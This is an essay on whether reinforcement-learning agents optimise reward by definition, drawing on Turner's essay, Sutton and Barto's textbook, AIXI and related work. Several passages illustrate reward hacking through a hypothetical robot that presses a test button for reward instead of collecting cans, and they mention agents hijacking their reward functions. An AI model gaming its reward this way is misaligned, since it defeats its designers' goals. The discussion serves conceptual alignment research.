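# Is reward by definition what reinforcement learning agents optimise?

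## The claim, and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that depends on how things went, and changes its behaviour in response. Engineers have used RL to train programs to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many people read that line as saying that trained systems try to maximise reward. Others think it describes the problem engineers set and leaves open what the trained systems will pursue.

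In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner quotes the textbook's definition and remarks that many people seem to expect very smart trained policies to optimise reward. Turner, who has a doctorate in RL theory and researches AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), disagrees. He writes that reward is not "in general, that-which-is-optimized by RL agents", and argues for two theses. The first is that agents built on neural networks will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". The second is that reward shapes the network and does not express how good an outcome is. In a footnote, he includes Sutton and Barto among the people who expect trained policies to optimise reward. In November 2022 he withdrew a statement in the essay about how reward changes a network, as not true in general. In September 2023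 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust behaviour directly from trial and error, without a model that predicts the results of actions.

The commenter vonnik objected that Turner had not made his terms clear. vonnik wrote that, by definition, reward "must be" what RL agents optimise: "If they do not do that, they are not RL agents." vonnik based this on usage in the field, where humans program RL agents to maximise reward, and the agents do it by changing their behaviour over many trials and testing each change against the reward they receive. vonnik allowed that Turner might mean something different by "reward" than Sutton does, but thought that in that case he should say so explicitly and contrast the new definition with the old one.

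On vonnik's view, an agent can optimise its reward function without doing what its programmer wants, and much of the comment is about this gap. In one example, a programmer rewards an agent for each step closer to the exit of a maze, but the maze has dead ends that stop an inch short of the exit, and the agent learns to walk into them. The programmer has written a poor reward function, but on vonnik's account the agent is still optimising it. vonnik also restricted the claim to "standard" agents, which take their reward function as given and have no action that would rewrite it. vonnik considered wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward, a separate discussion that would only confuse this one.

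Turner answered that the definitional claim was false, and pointed to the formula that policy gradient methods use to update a network. The formula makes actions that led to reward more likely in the situations where the agent took them. He found nothing further in the mathematics, and no instruction that the agent "shall optimize for reward explicitly". He granted that in some settings the process provably ends in a policy with the highest possible reward, but doubted that capable agents will operate in similar settings.

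The words "by definition" mattered because, if the inference from the definition is sound, anyone can know what a trained system will pursue before running any experiments. Turner later recalled, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that prominent writers were at the time forecasting doom from reward-optimising AI and "seemed to assume it would happen by the definition of RL". His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", a widely read catalogue of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster.

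### The loop, and what sits inside it

An RL problem has two sides, an agent and an environment, and time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives some description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward. In the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write the history that results as

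S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

where S stands for a state, A for an action and R for a reward. The reward for an action carries the number of the following step because it arrives together with the next state.

The reward signal is the number the agent receives at a given step. The reward function is the rule that determines this number from the states and the action. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "the reward", but an agent can receive the signal for a very long time without containing a copy of the rule.

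What counts in the end is a total. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with later rewards weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps after the next reward adds about 3.5 to the return. With γ at 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which makes sense when the interaction has a natural end, such as the end of a game.

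The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. It may be a lookup table or a neural network, and it may involve chance, giving each action a probability. The environment can also involve chance, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen. OpenAI's introductory course page *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes the central problem of the field as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

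The learning algorithm is the procedure that uses a record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy slightly. The policy takes in a state and outputs an action. Engineers can switch off the updates after training and deploy the policy where there is no reward signal, and it will still output actions.

The distinction between the learning algorithm and the learned policy matters to this dispute because "agent" can refer to either. vonnik's agent changes its behaviour over many trials, so it must include the learning algorithm. Turner writes of "RL agents" in the sentence that vonnik disputed, but of "learned policies" just before it and "the trained agent" just after. Such loose usage is common in the field. OpenAI notes that writers often say "policy" when they mean "agent", and gives the example "The policy is trying to maximize reward."

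### A robot with a can counter

One example in Sutton and Barto's textbook is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and earns a reward of 1 for each can. The robot runs on a battery, and in the fuller version of the example it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3.

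Suppose we add a can counter to the casing of the textbook's robot, and this counter produces the reward signal. When a can drops into the bin, the counter sends a 1. The counter also has a test button within reach of the robot's gripper, and pressing it sends a 10. The designer wants a tidy office and never thought about the button. But the reward function is whatever rule in fact determines the signal, so it includes the 10 for pressing the button.

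Suppose that a shift lasts 100 steps, that finding and binning a can takes five of them, and that the battery holds out. A robot that collects all day bins 20 cans and has an undiscounted return of 20. A robot that stands still and presses the button has a return of 1,000, in an office full of cans. (Whether pressing amounts to wireheading is arguable. The robot leaves the reward function as it was, yet it obtains the signal without the event that the signal was supposed to report.)

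### Three things that "optimise" can mean

Someone who asks what this robot optimises may be asking how people score it. The measure of success is the quantity used to score solutions to the problem, which in an RL problem is expected return. By this measure, constant pressing beats constant collecting fifty to one, whatever any actual robot does. Even an untrained robot, or one that spins in circles, has a score. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a forum reply to Turner, accepts his theses in a narrower form and, as its title suggests, attributes the maximising to the people who build the systems.

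The question may instead be about training. The training target is the quantity that the learning algorithm's updates tend to raise. A very simple algorithm might, after each shift, make the actions of that shift more likely in proportion to the return. Such updates tend to raise return, but they can only reinforce actions the robot has taken. If the untrained robot presses the button by accident once in a hundred steps, about 63 per cent of its first shifts will contain at least one press. Each press is worth ten cans, so pressing is likely to become more common. If the robot presses by accident only once in a million steps, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a thousand shifts will pass without a press. In that case, the updates make the robot better at collecting cans, but none of them reinforces pressing the button.

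The third meaning concerns the trained policy, whose aim is what it steers towards. This aim shows when it must choose between reward and the task. Suppose the updates are switched off and the robot is offered two rooms. One has plenty of cans, but the counter has no power, so binning them gives no reward. In the other, the counter works but there are no cans. Turner bases his definition of a "reward optimizer" on a choice of this kind: such an agent gets a lot of reward, and it also reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He illustrates this with a person choosing between the reward of eating pizza without the pizza and the pizza without the reward. A policy that chooses reward in this way is a reward-seeking policy. On Turner's definition, it need not represent reward explicitly. Nor does representing reward make a policy reward-seeking,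 since a robot might predict quite accurately that the button gives a reward of 10 and still go on collecting cans.

One choice between two rooms is weak evidence, though. A robot trained into a habit of pressing the button will also pick the room with the working counter, and it may press just as readily after someone cuts the wire. To find out whether the robot is pursuing the button or the reward, one would have to move the reward elsewhere, such as to a light switch, and see whether the robot follows. The robot must also be able to tell from its sensors or past experience that the reward has moved. Otherwise, its failure to follow would reflect ignorance of the move and wouldn't reveal its aim.

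Each of the three can hold without the others. For the robot that never happened to press the button, return is both the measure of success and the training target, but the robot's aim is something else. Its updates raised return throughout, though its score of 20 out of a possible 1,000 is poor. If it walks into the room with the dead counter and starts picking up cans, it is not seeking reward.

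The quantity people use to score an agent can also differ from the one its training algorithm increases. The textbook's can-collecting robot shows this even without the button. Suppose that searching on a full battery always collects one can per step, for a reward of 1, and runs the battery low one time in ten. Searching on a low battery collects a can nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot has to be rescued, for a reward of −3. Searching on a low battery then gives an average reward of 0.6 at the next step, while going to recharge gives 0. An algorithm whose updates count only the next reward will therefore teach the robot never to recharge, and the robot will average about 0.8 per step over a long run. A robot that always recharges when low averages about 0.91. People score both robots by long-run reward, but the algorithm was increasing only the next reward. Milder versions of this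 mismatch are common in practice. OpenAI remarks that engineers often set out to optimise the undiscounted return but use discount factors in the estimates that guide the updates.

A program can also have reward as its aim without being trained on it. An engineer could write a program that knows the reward function, works out which actions will bring the most reward, and carries them out. Nothing in this program learns, so it has no training target. It may even score badly if its map of the office is wrong. Return can also be the training target without being the measure of success. For example, a firm could train robots on the counter's signal but buy whichever one leaves the fewest cans on the floor, as judged by a camera.

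Both vonnik and Turner switch between these senses. vonnik's description of agents that adjust their behaviour over many trials concerns the training target, but in the same comment vonnik says that standard agents "attempt to maximize reward" and think of nothing else, which sounds like a claim about their aim. Turner defines a reward optimizer by its aim, but he answered vonnik's challenge with a formula for the updates. Inferring a claim in one sense from a claim in the other requires a further premise about what training on reward does to a policy.

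## What Sutton and Barto's textbook says reward is

vonnik's objection appealed to Sutton's meaning of "reward", so the textbook is the natural place to look for the missing premise. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began working together on learning systems in the late 1970s. They have published two editions of the book, in 1998 and 2018, and the line about learning "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal" is in both.

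After that line in the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto explain that "reinforcement learning", like "mountaineering", can mean a problem, a class of methods that work well on the problem, or the field that studies both. They think it essential to keep the three apart, and write that failing to distinguish problems from methods "is the source of many confusions".

Sutton and Barto formalise the reinforcement learning problem as the control of a Markov decision process that the agent does not fully know. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Defining such a problem includes specifying which rewards follow from which actions, so every possible policy has a score before anyone chooses a method for finding a good one.

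An exercise in the book shows that an agent can get a perfect score without learning what its designer wanted. A designer wants a robot to learn to run a maze, gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and adds up the rewards without discounting. The robot trains for a while and gets no better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask what is going wrong, and whether the designer has "effectively communicated to the agent" what it should achieve. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it took 20 steps or 20,000, so a robot that wanders until it happens to find the exit already has a perfect score. Elsewhere in the chapter they mention the usual remedy, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which would give the two runs scores of about −20 and −20,000.

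Sutton and Barto count any method "well suited" to solving reinforcement learning problems as a reinforcement learning method. They were blunter in the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), where they wrote that the subject is "defined not by characterizing learning methods, but by characterizing a learning problem". This matters for vonnik's claim that agents which do not optimise reward are not RL agents, because under the textbook's definition a method has to suit the problem but does not have to succeed. An engineer who runs a standard method on a hard problem and gets a useless policy has still done reinforcement learning.

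Evolutionary methods are an awkward case for this definition of the subject. An evolutionary program tries out many fixed policies, keeps the ones that collect the most reward, and repeats the process with random variations of them. In both editions, Sutton and Barto accept that these methods can solve RL problems but leave them out of the book. In 1998 they also excluded them from the term "reinforcement learning", for simplicity, because they had in mind learning while interacting with the environment. The individual policies don't learn anything, and they don't have to receive the reward because the program counts it, but the winning policy may still score very well.

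### A number from outside the agent

Sutton and Barto define reward as a number, "not an object or an event", in a note on terminology at the end of their 2018 chapter on psychology. Most people, and most psychologists, use the word for a thing or an event, such as food that an animal will work for. Sutton and Barto compare their reward to a signal inside a brain, which an attractive object, a memory or a hallucination can set off. Barto also describes reward as a real number in his handbook article *Reinforcement Learning*. The can-collecting robot's reward is therefore the 1 from the counter, not the can.

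The robot carries that counter on its casing, but in the textbook's terms the counter is part of the environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, or an animal's muscles. The computation of reward is always outside the agent, because it "defines the task facing the agent". In 1998 they wrote that the reward function "must necessarily be unalterable by the agent".

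Sutton and Barto place the reward function outside the agent, but they remark that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards depend on its actions. It may even know everything about its environment and still face a hard task, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Their definition therefore allows an agent to contain a complete copy of the reward function, or none at all.

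Pressing the test button does not breach this boundary, because it leaves the reward function unchanged. A robot that opened the casing and rewired the counter would be a harder case. We could treat the wiring as part of the state, so that the reward function covers whatever the counter sends under every possible wiring, or we could conclude that the designer drew the boundary in the wrong place. Either way, the requirement concerns how to set up a mathematical problem, and it does not prevent a real robot from rewiring its counter.

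### What changed in twenty years

The two editions differ in several places that bear on the dispute.

| | 1998 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the subject is | A learning problem | A problem, a class of methods and a field |
| What defines the goal | A "reward function", which maps each state (or state and action) to a number | A "reward signal", a number that the environment sends at each step |
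| The agent's sole objective | To maximise total reward "in the long run" | To maximise total reward "over the long run" |
| Part in learning | Reward may serve as "a basis for altering the policy" | Reward is "the primary basis for altering the policy" |
| Likeness to feelings | It would "not be inappropriate to identify rewards with pleasure and pain" | Rewards are "analogous to the experiences of pleasure or pain" |

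The move from function to signal changed the textbook's usage. In the 1998 edition, a rule defined the goal. In the 2018 edition, a stream of numbers defined it, although that edition also says that the process generating those numbers defines the agent's problem. Both uses of "reward" therefore have precedent in the textbook, but a reader may need to know whether an author today means the rule or the number.

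Sutton and Barto also became more careful about comparing reward with pleasure and more definite about reward's role in learning. The sentence about the agent's sole objective is almost identical in both editions, so the choice of edition doesn't affect what it can support.

### The strongest wording

Sutton and Barto write that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives", and they make similar statements elsewhere. They write that all RL agents "have explicit goals" and that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". In the preface to the first edition, reprinted in the second, they describe the idea behind their research as "a learning system that wants something" and adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal from its environment. They say they used to call this a "hedonistic" system. Both editions are dedicated to A. Harry Klopf, who had argued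 that systems that try to maximise something differ in kind from systems that seek an equilibrium.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes another passage from the 2018 edition, in which Sutton and Barto write that an RL agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". They say they are not insisting that the agent reaches the maximum.

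A reader who concludes from these sentences that RL agents pursue only reward is taking Sutton and Barto at their word. The sentences recur in the preface and in chapters 1, 3 and 14, and they describe what Sutton and Barto thought was new about their subject, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as loose talk. If the dispute were about whether Sutton and Barto think of an RL agent as something that tries to get reward, vonnik would be right.

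In their third chapter, though, Sutton and Barto call the agent "the learner and decision maker", which covers the learning algorithm as well as the policy. Most of their book concerns algorithms that go on learning as they act (they describe its focus as "core, online learning algorithms"). Such an agent keeps receiving reward and adjusting to it, so "trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" is a fair description of the algorithm and policy together. A network that engineers train, freeze and then deploy without any reward signal is not the usual case in the textbook, so I would not read a sentence about a learner as a prediction about what such a network will do.

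Some of the textbook's strong words, such as "explicit", are also weaker in context. Its opening examples include a chess player, a refinery controller and a newborn gazelle struggling to its feet. Sutton and Barto call the goals in these examples explicit in the sense that the agent can judge its progress from what it can sense directly. The gazelle calf, for instance, knows when it falls. This is a claim about what the agent can observe, and it does not require the calf to have anything like a representation of reward.

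"Action" is another such word. Many cognitive scientists reserve it for behaviour that results from knowing what the behaviour will bring about, and use "response" for reflexes and habits. Sutton and Barto note this in their remarks on terminology, but they call all of it action and express the difference by distinguishing model-free from model-based algorithms. So when they write that an agent seeks to maximise reward through its choice of actions, the agent may be acting out of habit.

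Sutton and Barto do not always attribute the objective to the agent. When they define the return, they ask which aspect of the sequence of rewards "we wish to maximize", and answer that "we seek to maximize the expected return". A few lines later, they again describe the agent as the one trying to maximize reward. This shift is harmless in a textbook, where the designer and the agent are supposed to be maximizing the same quantity. In ordinary speech, too, the objective of an activity can differ from a participant's own aim. The objective of chess is checkmate, even when one player is a child who only wants to move the knights around.

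The book's strongest claim is that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", and one of its own case studies contradicts this if we take it literally. Gautam Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb in rising columns of warm air. They wanted it to gain as much height as possible, so they first tried rewarding it at the end of each flight according to the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. By the textbook's definition, the agent's sole objective was to maximise this reward, but it did not learn to do so when flights were of realistic length.

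The researchers got better results when they changed the reward. At each one-second step, the reward was now a combination of the vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration from the previous step. After a few hundred flights of two and a half minutes each, the glider had learned to spiral upwards. The researchers still measured success by height, though they no longer used it as the training target.

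Rewarding a glider for strong rising air is in some tension with the advice in Sutton and Barto's third chapter that a reward signal should convey what the designer wants achieved and not how to achieve it. They say a chess program should earn reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. Strong rising air plays roughly the same role for a glider as captured pieces do for a chess player. The signal still worked, which suggests that the advice is a sound default with exceptions. It also suggests that the sentence about always learning to maximise reward is best read as part of the same advice. That sentence comes just before a warning that designers must choose rewards so that, "in maximizing them", the agent also achieves the designers' goals.

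### Reward and reinforcement

The 2018 edition has a separate term for the number that does the teaching. A reinforcement signal, as Sutton and Barto define it, is a number by which a learning algorithm multiplies a list of values to work out how far to change each of its parameters. In some algorithms the reinforcement signal is simply the reward. In most of those in the book, it is the reward corrected by the agent's own predictions. The main example is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

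δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, V(S) is its estimate of the return from the state it was in, V(S′) is its estimate from the state it has reached, and γ is the discount factor. The error, δ (delta), is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected a moment ago.

Suppose the can-collecting robot uses a discount factor γ of 0.9 and is in a corridor from which it expects a return of 5.5. It bins a can, receives a reward of 1, and moves to a spot from which it expects a return of 5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5.5 = 0. The robot learns nothing from the reward because the outcome matched its prediction. Suppose instead that it turns a corner, receives no reward, and sees a heap of cans in a place from which it expects a return of 8. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5.5 = 1.7, and the update makes the robot more likely to make that turn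 in future, even though the turn brought no reward.

The first edition has a simpler forerunner of this. Sutton and Barto ask how a learner can know whether a reward of 5 is large or small, and describe methods that compare each reward with an average of earlier ones. A reward of 5 makes the action more likely if that average is 3 and less likely if it is 8.

Sutton and Barto wanted the distinction mainly for neuroscience. In experiments in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, monkeys learned to press a lever when a light came on, and got a drop of apple juice for it. Early in training, many of the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Later, many of these neurons stopped responding to the juice and fired when the light came on. In a further task, firing dropped below its normal rate when a monkey pressed the wrong lever and no juice came. A pure reward signal would have kept tracking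 the juice, whereas a TD error behaves much as these neurons did. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used light to produce bursts of dopamine activity in rats when an expected reward failed to come. Rats normally respond less and less then, but these kept responding, so their behaviour was reinforced without the reward.

In the chapter on neuroscience, the reward signal and the environment together define the problem, and the reinforcement signal directs the changes to the agent. This differs somewhat from Turner's second thesis, that reward shapes the network and does not express how good an outcome is. In Sutton and Barto's vocabulary, the reinforcement signal is primarily what shapes the network, though they agree that reward is the main ingredient in that signal. They also write that reward defines "the good and bad events for the agent", which is close to what Turner denies.

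### The reward hypothesis

In chapter 3 of the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto state what they call the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. Abel and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 text by Sutton.

The reward hypothesis is a hypothesis because it could be false even if every definition in the book stayed the same. A problem with a reward signal is an RL problem even if some other goal can't be expressed in numbers. Sutton and Barto allow that their framework may not be enough to represent all goal-directed learning problems usefully, and one of their exercises asks students whether they can think of any clear exceptions.

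In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true, and Abel and colleagues summarise the result. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible outcomes. A reward function captures the goal if ranking agents by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by those preferences. On this reading, a suitable reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms.

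Four of the five are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Of any two outcomes, one must be better or both must be equally good (completeness). Preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse the choice between them (independence). And, roughly, no outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). Bowling and colleagues call the fifth γ-temporal indifference. In rough terms, putting the same step before two outcomes must keep their order and shrink the difference between them by the discount factor.

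People's preferences can violate these conditions. Suppose the robot's designer would rather have 10 cans for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 50 cans, an 89 per cent chance of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of none. The same designer would rather have a 10 per cent chance of 50 cans than an 11 per cent chance of 10, with no cans otherwise. Many people's choices about money follow this pattern, which economists call the Allais paradox. Write v(n) for the value of n cans. The first preference requires 0.11 × v(10) to be greater than 0.10 × v(50) + 0.01 × v(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No values satisfy both, so no reward function's ranking can match this designer's preferences.

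There are other reasons to doubt completeness. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, and ask how anyone would put a walk on the beach and a breakfast on one scale. They also point to proofs that reward functions of the usual kind cannot express some goals that involve risk or several criteria at once, and that rewards with several dimensions can express more than single numbers can. Although their title calls the hypothesis a dogma, they do not think it deserves the name. They credit it with much of the field's success, and ask only that researchers know what they are giving up when they express a goal as a reward function.

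I think the hypothesis matters less to the dispute between vonnik and Turner than it seems to. Even if it is true without exception, it implies only that every goal can be expressed by some reward function, not that a trained policy has the goal expressed by the reward function its designers used. The robot that collects cans and has never touched the test button behaves as though a can were worth 1 and a press worth nothing. This is a valid reward function, but it differs from the one the counter implements.

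### What follows from the definition

Anyone who accepts the textbook's definition has accepted that:

- Reward is a single number at each time step. Cans, apple juice and tidy offices may cause rewards, but they are not rewards.
- The number comes from outside the agent, even when a circuit in the robot's own casing computes it. The agent can influence it by acting, and cannot simply set it.
- The expected total of these numbers is the score for every attempt at the problem, including attempts by methods and policies that have no access to the number.

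One can accept all of this and still disagree about:

- How well a given agent will do. Sutton and Barto write "trying", and the first version of the glider tried and failed.
- Whether anything inside the agent represents reward. A lookup table of states and actions is a policy, and it has no entry for reward.
- What a policy will do once learning has stopped. The authors write that the policy "alone is sufficient to determine behavior", so if the counter breaks after the last update, whether the robot goes on collecting cans depends on its policy.

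## The view that an RL agent optimises reward by definition

vonnik's argument is short and valid. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The field defines reinforcement learning by the maximisation of reward.
2. "RL agent" is the field's name for a system that does this.
3. So a system that does not maximise reward is not an RL agent.

If both premises are true, no example can refute the conclusion. A married man is not a counterexample to the claim that bachelors are unmarried, because he is not a bachelor. Similarly, a trained robot that ignored reward would not be an RL agent, and people would have been wrong to call it one. Turner's statement that RL agents do not in general optimise reward would be a contradiction in terms, so no experiment could support it.

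### How the field uses the words

Other texts use language similar to Sutton and Barto's. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* characterises an RL agent partly by its goal, which "is to maximize its discounted reward". The other characteristics are that the agent knows the possible states and actions, observes its state and reward at each time, and then acts. Barto's handbook article likewise describes an agent that adjusts its policy to try to get more reward over time.

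Turner collected evidence for the first premise himself. In an appendix to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he goes through top search results for "reinforcement learning", including a survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. He adds that he too had believed that policies try to optimise reward, despite his doctorate. Turner thinks the field is mistaken, but vonnik could reply that a field can't be mistaken about its own definitions, any more than chess players can be mistaken about how a bishop moves.

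vonnik also had a reason for thinking that the definition fits real systems. Economists have to work out what people value from their choices and the prices they pay. With a standard RL agent, vonnik argued, there is nothing to work out, because a programmer wrote the reward function. The agent's behaviour reveals only new methods of achieving what the programmer had already fixed.

An example from Poole and Mackworth makes this view quite persuasive. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, where monsters can damage it and a repair station mends it. The agent is either damaged or undamaged, and a prize is either in one of the four corners or absent, so there are 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. The agent's only information is that there are 250 states and four actions, which state it is in, and what reward it has just received. Only the reward marks any state as better than another. If the agent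 comes to prefer some states, the preference must have come from reward, so it can seem to be a preference for reward.

### Agents with reward maximisation built in

The definition fits best in theoretical work on ideal agents. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sets out AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent in an unknown environment. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. With most of the subscripts left out, the rule for its action in cycle k is

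aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum ranges over computer programs q, each a hypothesis about the environment. AIXI discards programs that conflict with what it has perceived so far. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. The bracket contains the total reward from now until AIXI's life ends in cycle m. The max and Σ alternate through the future cycles, where each max selects AIXI's best action and each Σ takes a weighted average over the environment's possible responses. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan.

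Suppose the can-collecting robot ran AIXI and had only two programs left to consider. In one, the test button does nothing, and in the other, which is two bits longer, the button sends a reward of 10. That makes the weights four to one, so the robot gives the button a 20 per cent chance of working. Collecting cans for a whole shift earns a reward of 20. Pressing the button once and then doing whatever has proved better earns about 215 on average, because the one-in-five chance of a shift worth 1,000 outweighs the lost step. This robot would therefore press a button it had never touched, whereas the robot trained by trial and error first had to press it by accident.

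AIXI pursues reward because its formula maximises only a sum of rewards, not because training updates taught it to. Turner agrees that AIXI is "explicitly a reward-maximizer", but denies that it is the limiting form of any real-world intelligence trained by reinforcement learning. Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, since no computer can calculate its choices exactly.

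Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use "reinforcement-learning agent" as vonnik's second premise requires. They define four agents that choose actions by the same rule and learn about their environment in the same way, but differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future. The RL agent maximises the reward it receives. A second agent scores 1 if it reaches a given goal, a third scores by predicting its next input, and a fourth scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. In this scheme, an agent that maximises something other than reward isn't an RL agent.

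Others working on ideal agents described RL agents in the same way. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, held that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compared two chess agents. One has a utility function over positions and strives to reach a winning position on the board, while the other, an RL agent, "would try to make its sensors report maximum reward".

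These researchers all stipulated that their agents maximise reward, and worked out what such agents would do. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early work on the goals of advanced AI, turns this stipulation into a description of existing agents. Its note on goal systems refers to "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward", and cites Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, for the danger that such an agent will hijack its reward function. But a proof about agents that are defined as reward maximisers is not evidence that the programs of the day had the goal of maximising reward.

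Some of the theorists apply the definition only to perfect or ideal agents, whereas vonnik applies it to RL agents in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. They write that a "perfect" agent "by definition" always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Other agents get lower scores, and the measure would be useless if they did not count as agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that even AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, though no agent has a higher expected reward on the weighted average. De Font Reaulx, in slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, similarly defines an "ideal RL agent" as one that maximises expected discounted reward.

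*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, takes for granted that there is an agent maximising reward. It hypothesises that intelligence, and everything that goes with it, can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by that agent. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote and dispute this hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). The hypothesis concerns what else such an agent would develop, namely perception, language and social intelligence, so its truth doesn't depend on what "RL agent" means. The paper is therefore good evidence of how Sutton and his colleagues talk, but it gives no reason to think that a given trained network is such an agent.

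### Five awkward agents

On its first morning, the robot has a network with random weights and drives into desks. It is not maximising anything. Poole and Mackworth still use the word "agent" for a learner at this stage, when it knows only the possible states and actions.

vonnik supplied another case, a maze with one exit and two million decisions, 99 per cent of which end in an impasse. The agent never finds the exit. vonnik discussed this as an ordinary problem with an RL agent, to be solved with more computing power or by starting on easier mazes. If "RL agent" applied only to systems that succeed in maximising reward, there would be no RL agent here to fix. vonnik evidently meant something weaker, and elsewhere in the comment says that an agent "strives" for its rewards.

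Replacing "maximises" with "tries to maximise" handles both cases, provided that "trying" means running an algorithm whose updates tend to raise return. It helps less with a trained policy whose updates are off. That policy receives no reward and doesn't change, so it isn't trying in this sense. It may be trying in another sense, if reward is its aim, but one would have to test that, for instance by moving the reward to the light switch and watching what the policy does. vonnik could say that a frozen policy is no longer an RL agent, only the product of one. This is consistent and fits the textbook's emphasis on agents that learn as they act, but the definition would then not apply to the learned policies Turner was writing about.

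Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer in 2021. It is a sequence model, the kind of network that predicts the next word of a text, and they trained it on records of earlier runs. At each step of a run, the model receives the state and the return, which is the total reward still to come in that run, and learns to predict the action. After training, the user chooses the return the model should aim for. If it were trained on the shifts of many can-collecting robots and given a target return of 20, it should act like the robots that collected the most cans. Given a target of 3, it should act like one that collected few. Chen and colleagues found that the returns their model achieved closely followed the returns they requested. A model that collects three cans when given a target of 3 is working as intended, but it is neither maximising reward nor trying to.

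The paper that introduced Decision Transformer is subtitled "Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling", which suggests that the model is an RL agent. But Barto's article treats the conflict between trying new actions and exploiting known ones as a key feature of reinforcement learning, and a model that learns from a fixed set of records doesn't face that conflict. Someone who holds that RL agents optimise reward by definition therefore has some grounds for not counting Decision Transformer as one.

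Excluding agents with several rewards is harder. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which Vamplew and colleagues study, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective at every step. A weighted sum would combine these into a single reward, but maximising it can rule out the compromise that people want. Suppose one route through the office scores 10 for cans and 0 for quietness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. The office manager wants the third. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. An agent that takes the third route is therefore not maximising any weighted sum of its rewards. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge multi-objective learning as a special case within reinforcement learning.

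### A heart that does not pump

A better repair is to read "optimises reward" as a statement of function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that has stopped is still a heart, but a failing one. Likewise, an RL agent would be a system whose function is to get as much reward as possible, and a robot that drives into desks would be an RL agent that does this badly. This reading fits vonnik's description of maximising reward as "what RL agents are programmed by humans to do". An RL agent's function would come from its programmers, as a heart's comes from natural selection.

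The functional reading fits well with Barto's observation that, in practice, it usually matters more for a learning system to keep improving than to reach optimal behaviour. It also fits the word "subserving" in *Reward is Enough*. The reading handles most of the problem cases. The untrained robot has not yet begun to perform its function, and the agent in the huge maze is failing to perform its own. The frozen policy can also have getting reward as its function, because the process that produced it favoured whatever brought reward. The agent with several rewards requires a small change to the definition, which must replace the single number with a list and a rule for judging it. Only the sequence model set to a return of 3 remains a problem, since a high return would be a malfunction for that model.

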